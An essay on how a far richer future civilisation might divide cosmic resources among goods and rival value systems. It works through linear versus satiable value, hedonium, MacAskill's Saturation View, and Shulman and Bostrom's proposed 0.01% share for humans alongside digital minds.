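# Dividing future resources among different goods and rival value systems

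## What would be divided, among whom, and why

The division of future resources is a problem in ethics and political philosophy. Suppose that a civilisation comes to control far more resources than its members need, either because it can settle other galaxies or because advanced AI runs its economy. It could put everything to the one use it judges best, or it could split the total. It might split it between several things that are valuable in themselves, such as pleasure, knowledge and beauty, or between groups of people who disagree about what is valuable. Proposals include 0.01% for humans and the rest for digital minds, shares in proportion to one's confidence in each moral view, equal shares for everyone alive, and any starting shares so long as the holders can trade. Under any of these proposals, anyone who gives one good more room than another seems to have weighed the two, and it is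 unclear whether a split can respect the plurality of values without relying on unstated weights.

### Reachable galaxies and post-AGI wealth

Physics limits the total resources available to divide. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, and neither will any spacecraft. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. He estimates that it has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. *A Map of the Universe*, by the astrophysicists Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, separately estimates that our radio signals will only ever pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, near the bottom of Ord's range.

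People could probably use much less than this. The reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a thousandth of the matter, about 20 million galaxies. Ord adds that dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and it may be impossible to use either. His figures also assume the standard cosmological model, in which the density of dark energy (the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion) stays constant. If it doesn't, the limits could be quite different.

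There may be vast wealth to divide long before anyone reaches another galaxy. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, the people who decide how society goes will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. *Better Futures* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that if AI makes industry grow explosively, people might begin settling other star systems within years or decades, and the first settlers could capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available. A first-come rule might then leave very few people owning the galaxies, while equal shares would give many galaxies to people with no use for them.

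Cosmic expansion gives little reason to hurry. By Ord's figures, a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total. Any pressure to settle the division early would come from rival claimants.

### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different outlooks agree on a good deal today, so it may seem odd to plan for deep moral conflict over these resources. Nearly everyone favours health, wealth and autonomy, and some apparent moral disputes are actually about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it.

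Forethought suggests that this agreement exists because health, wealth and autonomy are instrumental goods, which help people towards almost any final end. If so, the agreement would not survive great wealth. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well, and a preference theorist, who thinks that getting what one wants does, will both support building a hospital. But once everyone has good healthcare, and technology allows people to shape minds and lives in detail, the two will start to pursue their final ends directly. The hedonist's ideal life might move towards uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the preference theorist would consider worse. The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but that is poor evidence that they will be close after a hundred miles.

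If better-informed people all came to share a single view, there would be no rival groups to divide resources among. Forethought accepts that advice from superintelligent AI would clear up many factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, but doubts that full agreement would follow. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them so alien that few would act on them. If there are none, people with different starting points and ways of reflecting need not reach the same view. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want the greatest total happiness, would need to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

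Nobody can test this argument yet, and I would not treat it as settled.

 The problem of division needs a weaker claim, though: it arises if some disagreement survives among people with the power to act on it.

### Goods and camps

A *good* here is anything valuable in itself, and a *camp* is a group of people with its own standard for judging futures. A moral view can also count as a camp if it is treated as a party with its own claim. Dividing resources among goods is easy to confuse with dividing them among camps.

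A division among goods takes place within a single value system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines monists as those who claim that there is only one ultimate value, and pluralists as those who claim that there are several, which do not reduce to each other or to a further "supervalue". A monist who thinks that only pleasure matters in the end can still value music and friendship for the pleasure they bring. But only a pluralist has several ultimate values to divide future resources among.

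A division among camps is between people who judge by different standards, and every one of them might be a monist. Suppose half of all galaxies go to pleasure and half to knowledge. This could be the plan of one pluralist who controls everything, or a treaty between hedonists and scholars. The pluralist has to defend the split by saying how pleasure and knowledge compare, whereas the parties to the treaty only have to say why they accept it, and neither need concede that the other's good is worth anything. Someone can also favor one kind of division without favoring the other. A pluralist dictator could spread resources over ten goods and leave nothing to people who reject her list, while a strict hedonist could give half the galaxies to the scholars to keep the peace.

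The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes moral pluralism from political pluralism, which concerns how far governments may restrict people's freedom to act on their values. One can defend toleration without believing that values are plural. However, Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, notes that if values are plural, a society may contain radically different moralities that are equally permissible, and that this might justify keeping particular conceptions of the good life out of public policy.

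### Linear and satiable value

How much a group loses by sharing depends on how quickly additional resources become less valuable to it. Value is *linear* if it doubles whenever resources double. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their sum of well-being. MacAskill calculates that, on a linear view, an ideal society limited to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value that is feasible. Value is *satiable* if a small amount of resources brings it close to its maximum. In an example from Forethought, a majority with fairly common-sense values turns the Milky Way into its utopia, while a utilitarian minority takes every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets very nearly the best future it could have had.

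The distinction does not match the one between selfish and altruistic aims, because some self-interested wants are insatiable. A person can want two thousand years of bliss twice as much as one thousand, or want to collect galaxies as others collect coins. Most self-interested wants are satiable, which is a reason to expect the very rich to spend more and more on others. But Forethought points out that billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. That is weak evidence about people a million times richer, but it counts against assuming that surplus wealth will flow to good causes.

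Some views that put a ceiling on value are still not satiable in practice. As MacAskill explains, the ceiling may apply to the universe as a whole, which could contain vast numbers of other civilisations. Human action would then change the total amount of goods only slightly, and over such a small range value rises almost linearly. A small share of resources is enough only if the ceiling applies to the difference that humanity makes and is low.

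### Three camps

Let total resources equal 1, and let a camp's *share*, s, be the fraction it can use as it wishes. A utilitarian camp values its share linearly, at s. A humanist camp, which wants a flourishing future for ordinary human beings, values its share at s/(s + 0.00001). A third camp, which cares only about knowledge, also values its share at s. For now, each camp is indifferent to what the others do with their shares.

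| Share | Value to the utilitarian or knowledge camp, as % of its maximum | Value to the humanist camp, as % of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.9% |

So 0.01% of everything gives the humanists about 91% of their maximum, and the other two camps together give up one part in ten thousand. Out of 20 billion galaxies, that share is 2 million. These humanists need much more to be satisfied than Forethought's common-sense majority, since the Milky Way alone would give them only about 0.0005% of their maximum. If slow ships cut the total to 20 million galaxies and the humanists still wanted 2 million, they would need 10% of everything.

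Each percentage measures a camp's success by its own standard, so the figures don't show whether 91% for the humanists matters more than 50% for the utilitarians.

A split is *Pareto efficient* if no camp can do better by its own standard without another doing worse by its own. In this example, all three camps always prefer more to less, so a split is efficient exactly when it leaves nothing idle. Efficiency therefore doesn't determine how much each camp should get, since giving the utilitarians everything is efficient and so is giving each camp a third.

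### Four reasons to split

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, defend the 0.01% share for humans by citing moral error, moral pluralism, game theory and realpolitik in a single sentence. It helps to take the possible reasons for a split one at a time:

1. Diminishing returns. If the first galaxies do a great deal for a good or a camp and later ones do little, the later ones may achieve more elsewhere.
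2. Moral uncertainty. Someone who is unsure which view is right may set something aside for the views she thinks are probably wrong.
3. Fairness to people who disagree. People may have a claim to some of the resources because they are people, whether or not their values are correct.
4. Avoiding conflict. Camps that each get something acceptable have less reason to fight over the whole.

These reasons may justify different shares. Diminishing returns favour a small share for the humanists but give no reason to split the rest between the utilitarians and the knowledge camp, since both value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. On one approach to moral uncertainty, a person with 50%, 20% and 30% confidence in the three views might divide the resources in those proportions. Fairness could mean a third for each camp or an equal amount for each person. If nine in ten people were humanists,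 the second rule would give that camp 90% of the resources, nearly all of it beyond what it needs. Shares that avoid conflict depend on power. A camp able to seize or destroy half the galaxies would have to receive enough that it would expect to do worse by fighting, even if it had few members and poor arguments.

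## One best use for everything, or a best mixture of goods

The simplest plan for 20 billion galaxies is to find the use that does the most good per unit of resources and put everything into it. This plan follows if value is linear in resources and one use yields more than any other. A planner could therefore choose it without being selfish or thinking that other goods are worthless.

Suppose the best use yields e₁ units of value per unit of resources, and another use yields e₂. Moving a share s of resources from the first to the second lowers total value by s(e₁ − e₂), which is a fraction s(1 − e₂/e₁) of the maximum. If the second use is half as good, giving it 10% of resources lowers total value by 5%. If it is a thousandth as good, the loss is almost the full 10%. Each 1% moved lowers total value by the same amount, from the first to the last.

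### Hedonium

The usual example of a single best use is hedonium. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Hedonium* defines it as the arrangement of the universe's resources that best produces pleasurable experience. Shulman (2012) introduced the term in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* while discussing computer hardware that could emulate animal nervous systems using much less energy. A hedonist with linear values would want to turn every reachable star system into such hardware.

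In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain why linear values lead to repetition. On a linear view, each large parcel of space adds to the total independently of what the other parcels contain, so the best arrangement for one parcel is the best for all. Two arrangements are unlikely to tie exactly for best. The best one might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

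They also expect the best use to be far better than nearly every other. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have fat-tailed distributions, in which a few cases are many times larger than the rest, and they think the same is true of the value of experiences. In one preliminary survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. But the case for a single use requires only that one use be better than the others. The size of its lead determines how much value is lost when resources go to anything else.

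It is less clear which resources and effort the ranking should count. Shulman compared pleasure and pain by the energy they use, and the philosopher Simon Knutsson points out that this leaves out the difficulty of producing the hardware and software. The effort of designing them once would hardly matter across 20 billion galaxies, but manufacturing takes resources for every copy and could change which use ranks first.

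For someone who accepts linear value, even 0.01% of all resources is a lot to give away. If there are 10^22 reachable stars, 0.01% is 10^18 stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people living at any one time. If each of those stars could support such a society, together they would hold 10^29 people at once. Using them for something half as good would be as bad as losing 5 × 10^28 of those lives at every moment.

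If value is linear in resources, the other 99.99% is worth 9,999 times as much as the 0.01%, however large the 0.01% is in absolute terms. A planner should therefore hand over the 0.01% if doing so multiplies her chance of controlling the rest by more than about 1.0001. The argument counts against giving resources away for nothing, but it doesn't settle how much a linear maximiser should give up for peace or cooperation.

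If value is linear in resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, because the utopia is limited to one solar system. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt linearity. MacAskill also notes that a classical utilitarian might not treat resources linearly in practice. If there is some chance of producing infinite value, she might try the most promising way first and then less promising ones, so each further galaxy would add less to the probability of success. She would still want everything to serve one aim, but that aim could require many different projects.

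### When one standard chooses a mixture

A pluralist who values both knowledge and beauty for their own sake might still devote all resources to one of them. Whether she wants some of each depends on how the two goods combine.

Let K and B be the amounts of knowledge and beauty, let total resources equal 1, and let one unit of resources produce one unit of either good. Suppose the pluralist judges futures by

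V = 0.6K + 0.4B.

If she puts everything into knowledge, V is 0.6. If she divides resources 60/40, it is only 0.52, and an even split gives 0.50. Each unit she moves from beauty to knowledge gains 0.6 and loses 0.4, however little beauty is left, so she should keep moving resources until none go to beauty. With constant returns, she allocates as a monist would. A small change can reverse the plan. If a unit of resources produced twice as much beauty as knowledge, it would yield 0.8 through beauty and 0.6 through knowledge, and she should devote every galaxy to beauty.

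Now suppose that she multiplies the goods instead:

V = K^0.6 × B^0.4.

Suppose the value of a future is V = k^0.6 × (1 − k)^0.4, where k is the share of resources that goes to knowledge and the rest goes to beauty. A future that lacks either good is worth nothing. V is highest where 0.6/k = 0.4/(1 − k), which gives k = 0.6 and a value of about 0.51, so the best shares are the same as the weights. This split doesn't depend on how many resources each good takes to produce. If beauty took twice as many, the 40% would produce half as much of it, but every future with some beauty in it would be worth less by the same factor, so 60/40 would still be best.

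In both examples, the planner wants a split that she cannot improve by moving resources. If one more unit would do more good in knowledge than in beauty, she should move it to knowledge. At the best split, marginal value per unit of resources must be equal across all the goods that receive anything, and no higher for any good that receives nothing. In the additive example, the marginal values stay at 0.6 and 0.4, so the good with the higher value should get all the resources. In the multiplicative example, a good's marginal value rises without limit as its share approaches zero, so both goods should get some.

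Equalizing marginal values finds the best split only if returns are constant or diminishing. If total value is V = K² + B², where K and B are the shares of resources given to two goods, marginal values are equal at 50/50. But that split gives the lowest possible value, 0.5, while putting everything into either good gives 1. A planner with increasing returns should put everything into one good, even if she values the two equally.

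A mixture can also be best when the values of the goods are added rather than multiplied. With V = 0.6√K + 0.4√B, each good has diminishing returns, and the best split is about 69/31. The weights are still 0.6 and 0.4, so a planner's split doesn't show her weights unless one also knows how quickly returns diminish, though she does need weights to choose the split.

### How much a view demands of the future

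Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly ask how easily a civilisation could reach most of the value available to it. They value extinction at 0 and a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call any future above 0.5 mostly great and any above 0.9 a eutopia. They call a moral view fussy if very few of the likely futures are mostly great by its standard.

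Linear views are fussy because they require a future to use nearly all available resources and to devote nearly all of them to the right thing. If pleasure is the only good, a universe full of people who study, make art and fall in love may waste an enormous amount of material that could have been hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If study, art and love also matter in themselves, a universe of hedonium may lose almost all the value it could have had. Both universes would be full of contented beings, so no complaints would reveal the mistake.

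Moorhouse and MacAskill think that whether a view with a low ceiling on value is easy to satisfy depends on how it combines goods with bads. Suppose it totals them separately, with a ceiling on each, and that one star system of good lives gets more than halfway to the ceiling on goods. If a civilisation fills 10^22 stars and uses one part in 10^22 for something bad, the bads amount to a whole star system, which is more than halfway to their own ceiling. Even with the goods near their maximum, the total is below 0.5. Someone with this view would need very few galaxies for good things, but would still care a great deal about what happened in all the others.

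A view that subtracts bads from goods before applying the ceiling is much easier to satisfy, but it strangely implies that a universe with a million galaxies of suffering, just enough good elsewhere to cancel it, and one more happy star system counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views are easygoing. I find their case stronger for linear views than for bounded ones, where it relies heavily on treating a single star system of bads as a loss comparable to everything good in the universe.

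They also suggest that value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future could score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, averaging 0.78, and be worth only 0.02. If there are five factors and each is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034.

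This toy model explains how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future, but the evidence for multiplying the factors comes mostly from within individual lives. Severe depression can spoil a life in which everything else goes well, but it doesn't follow that a galaxy without art spoils a galaxy full of it a billion light years away. The factors also don't have to compete for resources. The same people can be happy, free and different from one another, and if some way of living supplies every factor, a planner might do best to repeat it everywhere. Multiplying the factors gives a reason to include all of them, but it supports dividing the galaxies among different uses only where no single use (or hybrid good) can provide them all.

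### The Saturation View

A different reason for a mixture is that a good may lose value when it is repeated. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft MacAskill released in April, based on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, develops this idea into a formal theory. It begins with two worlds. In *Variety*, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and hardly any two are alike. In *Homogeneity*, the same number of people exist, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

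Two common principles imply that Homogeneity is better than Variety. By the Pareto principle for well-being, raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person is an improvement, since some people gain and nobody loses. The new world has the same number of people at the same level of well-being as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good by the principle of anonymity, under which only the number of lives at each level matters. Homogeneity is therefore better than the original Variety, and this conclusion is hard to avoid on any theory in which only levels of well-being matter.

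MacAskill offers several reasons to resist the idea that all resources should go to one best use. Given an extremely long life, most people would not choose to relive their best moment forever, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. The first *David* seems to have had more value than each later replica. And if some wonderful experience never happened because another was very slightly more efficient, that would seem a great loss. He grants that variety helps people learn and is a sensible hedge when we are unsure what matters, but he doesn't think these benefits fully explain the intuition in its favor.

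In the theory, all possible kinds of experience are points on a map, with similar kinds close together. (The theory could instead take whole lives as its units, but MacAskill leans towards experiences and other events within lives.) Each good experience adds intensity at its own point, in proportion to its well-being, and some at nearby points. A function φ then converts intensity into illumination. It rises more and more slowly towards a limit of 1, so a bright region gains little from further additions. The value of a world is

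V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

Here I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience at point s, C(s) is the most value that point can contribute, and μ gives the size of each region. Total value has a ceiling. An experience's type does not include its level of well-being, so people do not add variety merely by being worse off than others.

MacAskill illustrates this with a grid of nine cells, where a cell containing x units of well-being has value φ(x) = x/(x + 1). An experience spreads its well-being equally over its own cell and the cells that touch it. Eight units of well-being in one corner therefore put 2 units in each of four cells, for a total value of 2.67. Adding another eight units of the same kind raises the total only to 3.2, whereas adding them in the opposite corner would raise it to 4.8. One kind of experience can reach six cells at most,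 so a world with only one kind is always worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

The grid makes variety look easier to achieve than MacAskill intends. Two kinds of experience on opposite sides of the grid together reach all nine cells, so two enormous monocultures could also approach 9. The full theory would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each experience reaching only a tiny fraction of them.

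Copies still have value under the saturation view. In his responses to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the first. A planner should therefore start where the hedonist does, with the most efficient experience, and repeat it until another copy adds less value per unit of resources than something different would. This applies the equal-marginal-value condition to kinds of experience.

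How soon she should switch depends on numbers that nobody knows. Forethought imagines that one kind of experience needs more than 10^36 copies to reach half its maximum value. With today's population, value would then be practically linear. Spread over 10^22 stars, however, that is 10^14 copies per star, which a hundred billion people around each star could supply by having the experience a thousand times each, so a universe-wide monoculture would run far into diminishing returns. If the limit were high enough, it would not, and the best future under the Saturation View would be much the same as under linear hedonism.

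The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits no one. *The Reified Referent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops the point with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In the first world, one person has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the second, both have the meal. If all these experiences are equally good, neither person has any reason to prefer the first world, yet the Saturation View ranks it higher.

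MacAskill accepts that variety is a feature of the whole pattern rather than a benefit to anyone in it, but replies that strict Pareto would also rule out any independent value in art, knowledge or the natural environment. This is a good answer for a pluralist who already values such things for their own sake, but it gives a hedonist much less reason to change her mind. One can also object to the monoculture without valuing variety for its own sake. A commenter on MacAskill's responses suggests that a good life may require relationships with people unlike oneself. The smallest unit worth copying would then be a community or an improved Earth, and a universe of repeated Earths is less obviously impoverished.

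Suffering is a more serious problem. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, then once there is enough of some kind of torment, adding more makes the world almost no worse. A reader of Forethought's newsletter gives the example of moving infinitely many people from eternal bliss to eternal torment so that one person can eat an M&M. This could be an improvement if the relevant kinds of experience were already saturated. The draft calls this the problem of "cheap suffering" and treats negative value as the strongest argument against the view. Letting suffering add up without limit would avoid the problem, but then a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh near-certain utopia.

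A related difficulty arises if the universe is infinite and already contains every kind of experience infinitely often, because nothing people did could add to that range of experience. MacAskill suggests using infinitesimal differences to rank actions in that case, but every future open to us would still have the same ordinary value.

The map's distances and sizes also need a basis. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises the picture of experience as a territory with a fixed structure that one can measure and score. MacAskill leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could settle the distances and sizes, and is willing to choose them because they give plausible results. But C(s) and μ determine how much each kind of experience can contribute, so choosing the map already involves judging how much awe should count relative to affection.

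### A future without beauty

Suppose that a civilisation has enough resources for a million units in total and puts them all into knowledge and none into beauty. Every standard in the table gives knowledge a weight of 0.6 and beauty a weight of 0.4. For the Saturation View, let K be well-being from understanding things and B be well-being from appreciating beauty. These occupy separate regions of the map, so V = 0.6K/(K + 1) + 0.4B/(B + 1). Each entry shows value as a percentage of the maximum possible under that standard.

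| Standard | Best share for beauty | Value with no beauty | Value with 0.01% for beauty | Value with 1% for beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, constant returns | 0% | 100% | 99.997% | 99.7% |
| Additive, square roots | 31% | 83% | 84% | 88% |
| Multiplicative | 40% | 0% | 5% | 31% |
| Saturation, two separate regions | 45% | 60% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

With the same weights, how the goods combine determines whether a future without beauty is ideal, regrettable or worthless, and how strong the case is for giving beauty a small share. On the Saturation View, giving beauty 0.01% of all resources avoids nearly all of the loss, because a hundred units of beauty come close to the limit for that region. On the multiplicative standard, the same share still loses 95% of the value. A pluralist who wants to set aside a token amount for each good therefore needs to believe that the goods are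 satiable, not just that each is indispensable.

Where regions of the map do not overlap, their values add up, so leaving out a good loses exactly the value its region would have contributed. Where they do overlap, the loss is smaller. A future without one style of music would lose very little if it were full of similar styles. With trillions of trillions of kinds of experience, losing any one would hardly matter. Leaving out most of the map would matter a great deal, and MacAskill thinks this could happen even in a future of joyful and very diverse lives. If those lives were all recognisably human in origin, with no alien or AI-like forms of experience, the civilisation might achieve only a small fraction of its potential value.

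## A small guaranteed share for humans

A civilisation that wanted as much well-being as possible from its galaxies might have no use for humans. Feeding and housing human bodies takes a lot of resources, and most human pleasures soon wear off. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds (conscious minds that run on computers) could get far more well-being out of the same resources. Their proposed compromise therefore leaves humans only 0.01% of resources.

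### Super-beneficiaries

*Super-beneficiary* is Shulman and Bostrom's term for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. It replaces "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a creature he invented in 1974 to argue against utilitarianism. The monster gains more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it, so maximising total well-being means sacrificing everyone else to it.

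Digital minds could come to resemble this creature in several ways. Software is easy to copy, so once one digital mind exists, anyone with enough hardware can make a million more. Digital minds may also take few resources to support, since they need no food or housing and never fall ill. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, using it for digital minds would sustain 120 times as much life.

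They could also think thousands of times faster than we do, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, so speed doesn't reduce the computation needed for each year of experience. But it lets one individual keep benefiting from extra resources long after a human would have run out of uses for them.

Finally, digital minds might feel pleasures stronger than any human has felt. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire, but no meal or mating gains it nearly as much in the same time. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers could design digital minds without this imbalance.

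In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers argues that copying doesn't belong on this list. Suppose a thousand digital minds each use as many resources as one human and live equally well. Together they have a thousand times the well-being of one human but also use a thousand times the resources, so moving resources from a human to them wouldn't increase total well-being. Mathers accuses Shulman and Bostrom of confusing the claim that digital minds will collectively have more well-being with the claim that they will produce it more efficiently.

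This is a fair criticism of the list, though Mathers allows that the passage on copying may just be in the wrong part of the paper. The conclusion still holds, because low living costs alone would make digital minds more efficient. Copying determines how quickly they could use all the available resources. It would also matter if stipends or votes were given out equally, since every copy could claim both.

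Mathers points out, however, that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence for low living costs beyond the expectation that hardware will keep getting cheaper. He also worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever and stop functioning. Shulman and Bostrom can reply that only one of the nine routes to superhuman welfare they describe has to work.

If super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism implies that they should get all resources, because each unit does more good with them than with humans. It also implies that we should let humanity die out once it is no longer useful to them.

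A society could avoid this conflict by never creating super-beneficiaries. If morality is only about benefiting people who exist anyway, nobody would have a complaint. A total utilitarian, however, would think the society had given up almost all the value the future could have had. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of the first view gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. As Mathers replies, one can think that creating happy people is neutral without thinking that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off.

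### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. The table uses the factor of 120 from the energy example. For judgments based on total well-being, it also assumes that each group's well-being is proportional to its resources.

| Policy | Value by the total utilitarian standard, as % of maximum | Value by an ordinary human standard, as % of maximum |
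|---|---|---|
| All to humans | 0.8% | 100% |
| All to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0% |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 99.99% | over 90% |

The 99.99% figure follows if value is linear in resources. The utilitarian loses slightly less than 0.01%, because humans get some well-being from their share.

The 90% figure is harder to justify. Shulman and Bostrom support it by noting that digital minds would make the economy many orders of magnitude larger than today's. Mathers complains that they never explain why humans would then lose so little by giving up the rest. Presumably they are relying on diminishing returns, but the figure then depends on how quickly returns diminish.

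Suppose that total resources are a billion times what humanity has now. A 0.01% share would make humanity 100,000 times richer. If human lives improved in proportion to wealth, that share would provide 0.01% of the maximum value. If every tenfold increase in wealth added the same amount of value, it would provide 56%, because humanity would get five of the nine possible tenfold increases. Reaching 90% on that assumption would require total resources of at least 10^40 times today's. With a billion times today's resources, the humanist camp described earlier, whose value levels off, would get 91%.

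Diminishing returns are therefore not enough; human values must be satiable. Bostrom had earlier raised a doubt about this. Mathers notes that *Astronomical Waste* (2003) suggested people in a world with digital minds might find new, resource-intensive ways to reach very high levels of well-being. Both papers are tentative, so they don't contradict each other, but the 90% figure is a guess about what people will want.

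If the guess is right, the compromise is very attractive to both sides before anyone knows who will control the future. By the human standard, a guaranteed 0.01% of resources is better than a gamble in which one side wins everything, unless humans have more than a 90% chance of winning. The compromise is also better by the utilitarian standard unless super-beneficiaries have more than about a 99.99% chance. At even odds, each side can expect only about half of its maximum from the gamble.

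Shulman and Bostrom give four reasons for the compromise. Two of them, moral error and moral pluralism, would still apply to someone who already controlled everything. She might set aside 0.01% of resources because utilitarianism could be wrong, or because she thinks other values deserve a place. The other two, game theory and realpolitik, give her a reason only while humans have some power to help or hinder her.

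None of these reasons singles out 0.01%. A share of 0.1% would still leave the utilitarian with 99.9% of her maximum and would raise the humanist camp from 91% to 99%. The 0.01% figure illustrates how small a sacrifice a compromise could require, and the right share might be larger.

Shulman and Bostrom would also include measures in the compromise against the mass production of suffering, even if these left humans somewhat worse off. Utilitarians have a very strong interest in preventing the creation of superhumanly miserable minds, and humans can flourish without them.

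### One reserved galaxy

Bostrom had proposed a much smaller reserve in *Superintelligence* (2014). He was considering whether to build a superintelligent AI that would find out what is morally right and do it. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true, the AI might convert everything within reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so we would probably all die. Bostrom suggested sparing one galaxy, such as the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years, while leaving a hundred billion others for pleasure.

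One galaxy in a hundred billion is 0.000000001% of the total. The human share that he and Shulman later proposed, 0.01%, is ten million times larger. A single galaxy would satisfy Forethought's common-sense majority, so the larger share makes sense only if people might want much more than one galaxy, or if the total turns out to be much smaller.

Bostrom accepted that someone who prefers the reserve is not unconditionally committed to doing what is morally permissible, but he called the preference "consistent with placing great weight on morality". Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees. He thinks the amount of hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant, because the decision changes only what happens in the Milky Way. Choosing the reserve might mean choosing 10^24 thriving beings over 10^45 even happier ones. He suggests that defending that choice by pointing to the other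 galaxies may be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

If value is linear, Haggstrom is right that a loss doesn't become less serious because there is a lot of value elsewhere. A utilitarian who was certain of her theory could defend the reserve only as a concession made in return for something else. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way, and doubts only that doing so shows much respect for morality if hedonistic utilitarianism is true.

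### From humans to other modest values

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, extend the idea of a small guaranteed share beyond human welfare. They ask how superintelligence should change the priorities of people who start from many different positions, and they don't defend a particular moral theory. One of their conclusions is that a very rich world should be at least slightly generous to a wide range of values.

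Suppose everyone alive is to have an income of $40,000 a year. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output would pay for this if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, which takes about six doublings. By the same arithmetic, 0.01% would be enough after another nine doublings. If the economy doubled every year, 5% would be enough after six years, but 0.01% would not be enough until after fifteen.

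In 2017, 0.01% of world output was about one dollar per person. A fixed share that would eventually make everyone extremely rich could leave people destitute at first, so the guarantee may need to start as an income and later become a percentage of output.

Once an economy is large enough, the most important thing is that the share is not zero. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. Whether it gave 0.1% or 10% might then matter much less than whether it gave anything. They also imagine a planner who cares a great deal about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor society she might allow factory farming, but in a rich enough one even her slight concern would lead her to discourage it.

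They call this minimal generosity *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity. It covers satiable values that others oppose only because of the resources they would use. A camp that wanted one planet for torturing animals would therefore get nothing, even though one planet is a tiny share of the available resources.

Bostrom and colleagues give three reasons to guarantee humans a small share. Many people today would prefer a future that includes it, those in power might be wrong about which values matter, and there may be a duty to be charitable when it costs almost nothing. They argue separately for benefiting every person alive when superintelligence arrives. The transition would put everyone at risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, so fairness requires that she share in the benefits. Because this is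 a claim to compensation, its size should depend on the risk she faced, regardless of how little a utilitarian thinks can be spared.

Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about moral views in general. A small fraction of all resources could provide near-best futures by the standards of many easily satiable views, and the essay recommends aiming for this.

The total set aside depends on how many camps qualify and how much each needs. At 0.01% each, 1,000 camps would take 10% of everything, and 10,000 would leave nothing for anyone else. At one galaxy each, 1,000 camps would take only 0.000005% of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. A fixed share for every camp would also encourage camps to split. Humanists could claim twice as much by separating into those who prefer cities and those who prefer the countryside.

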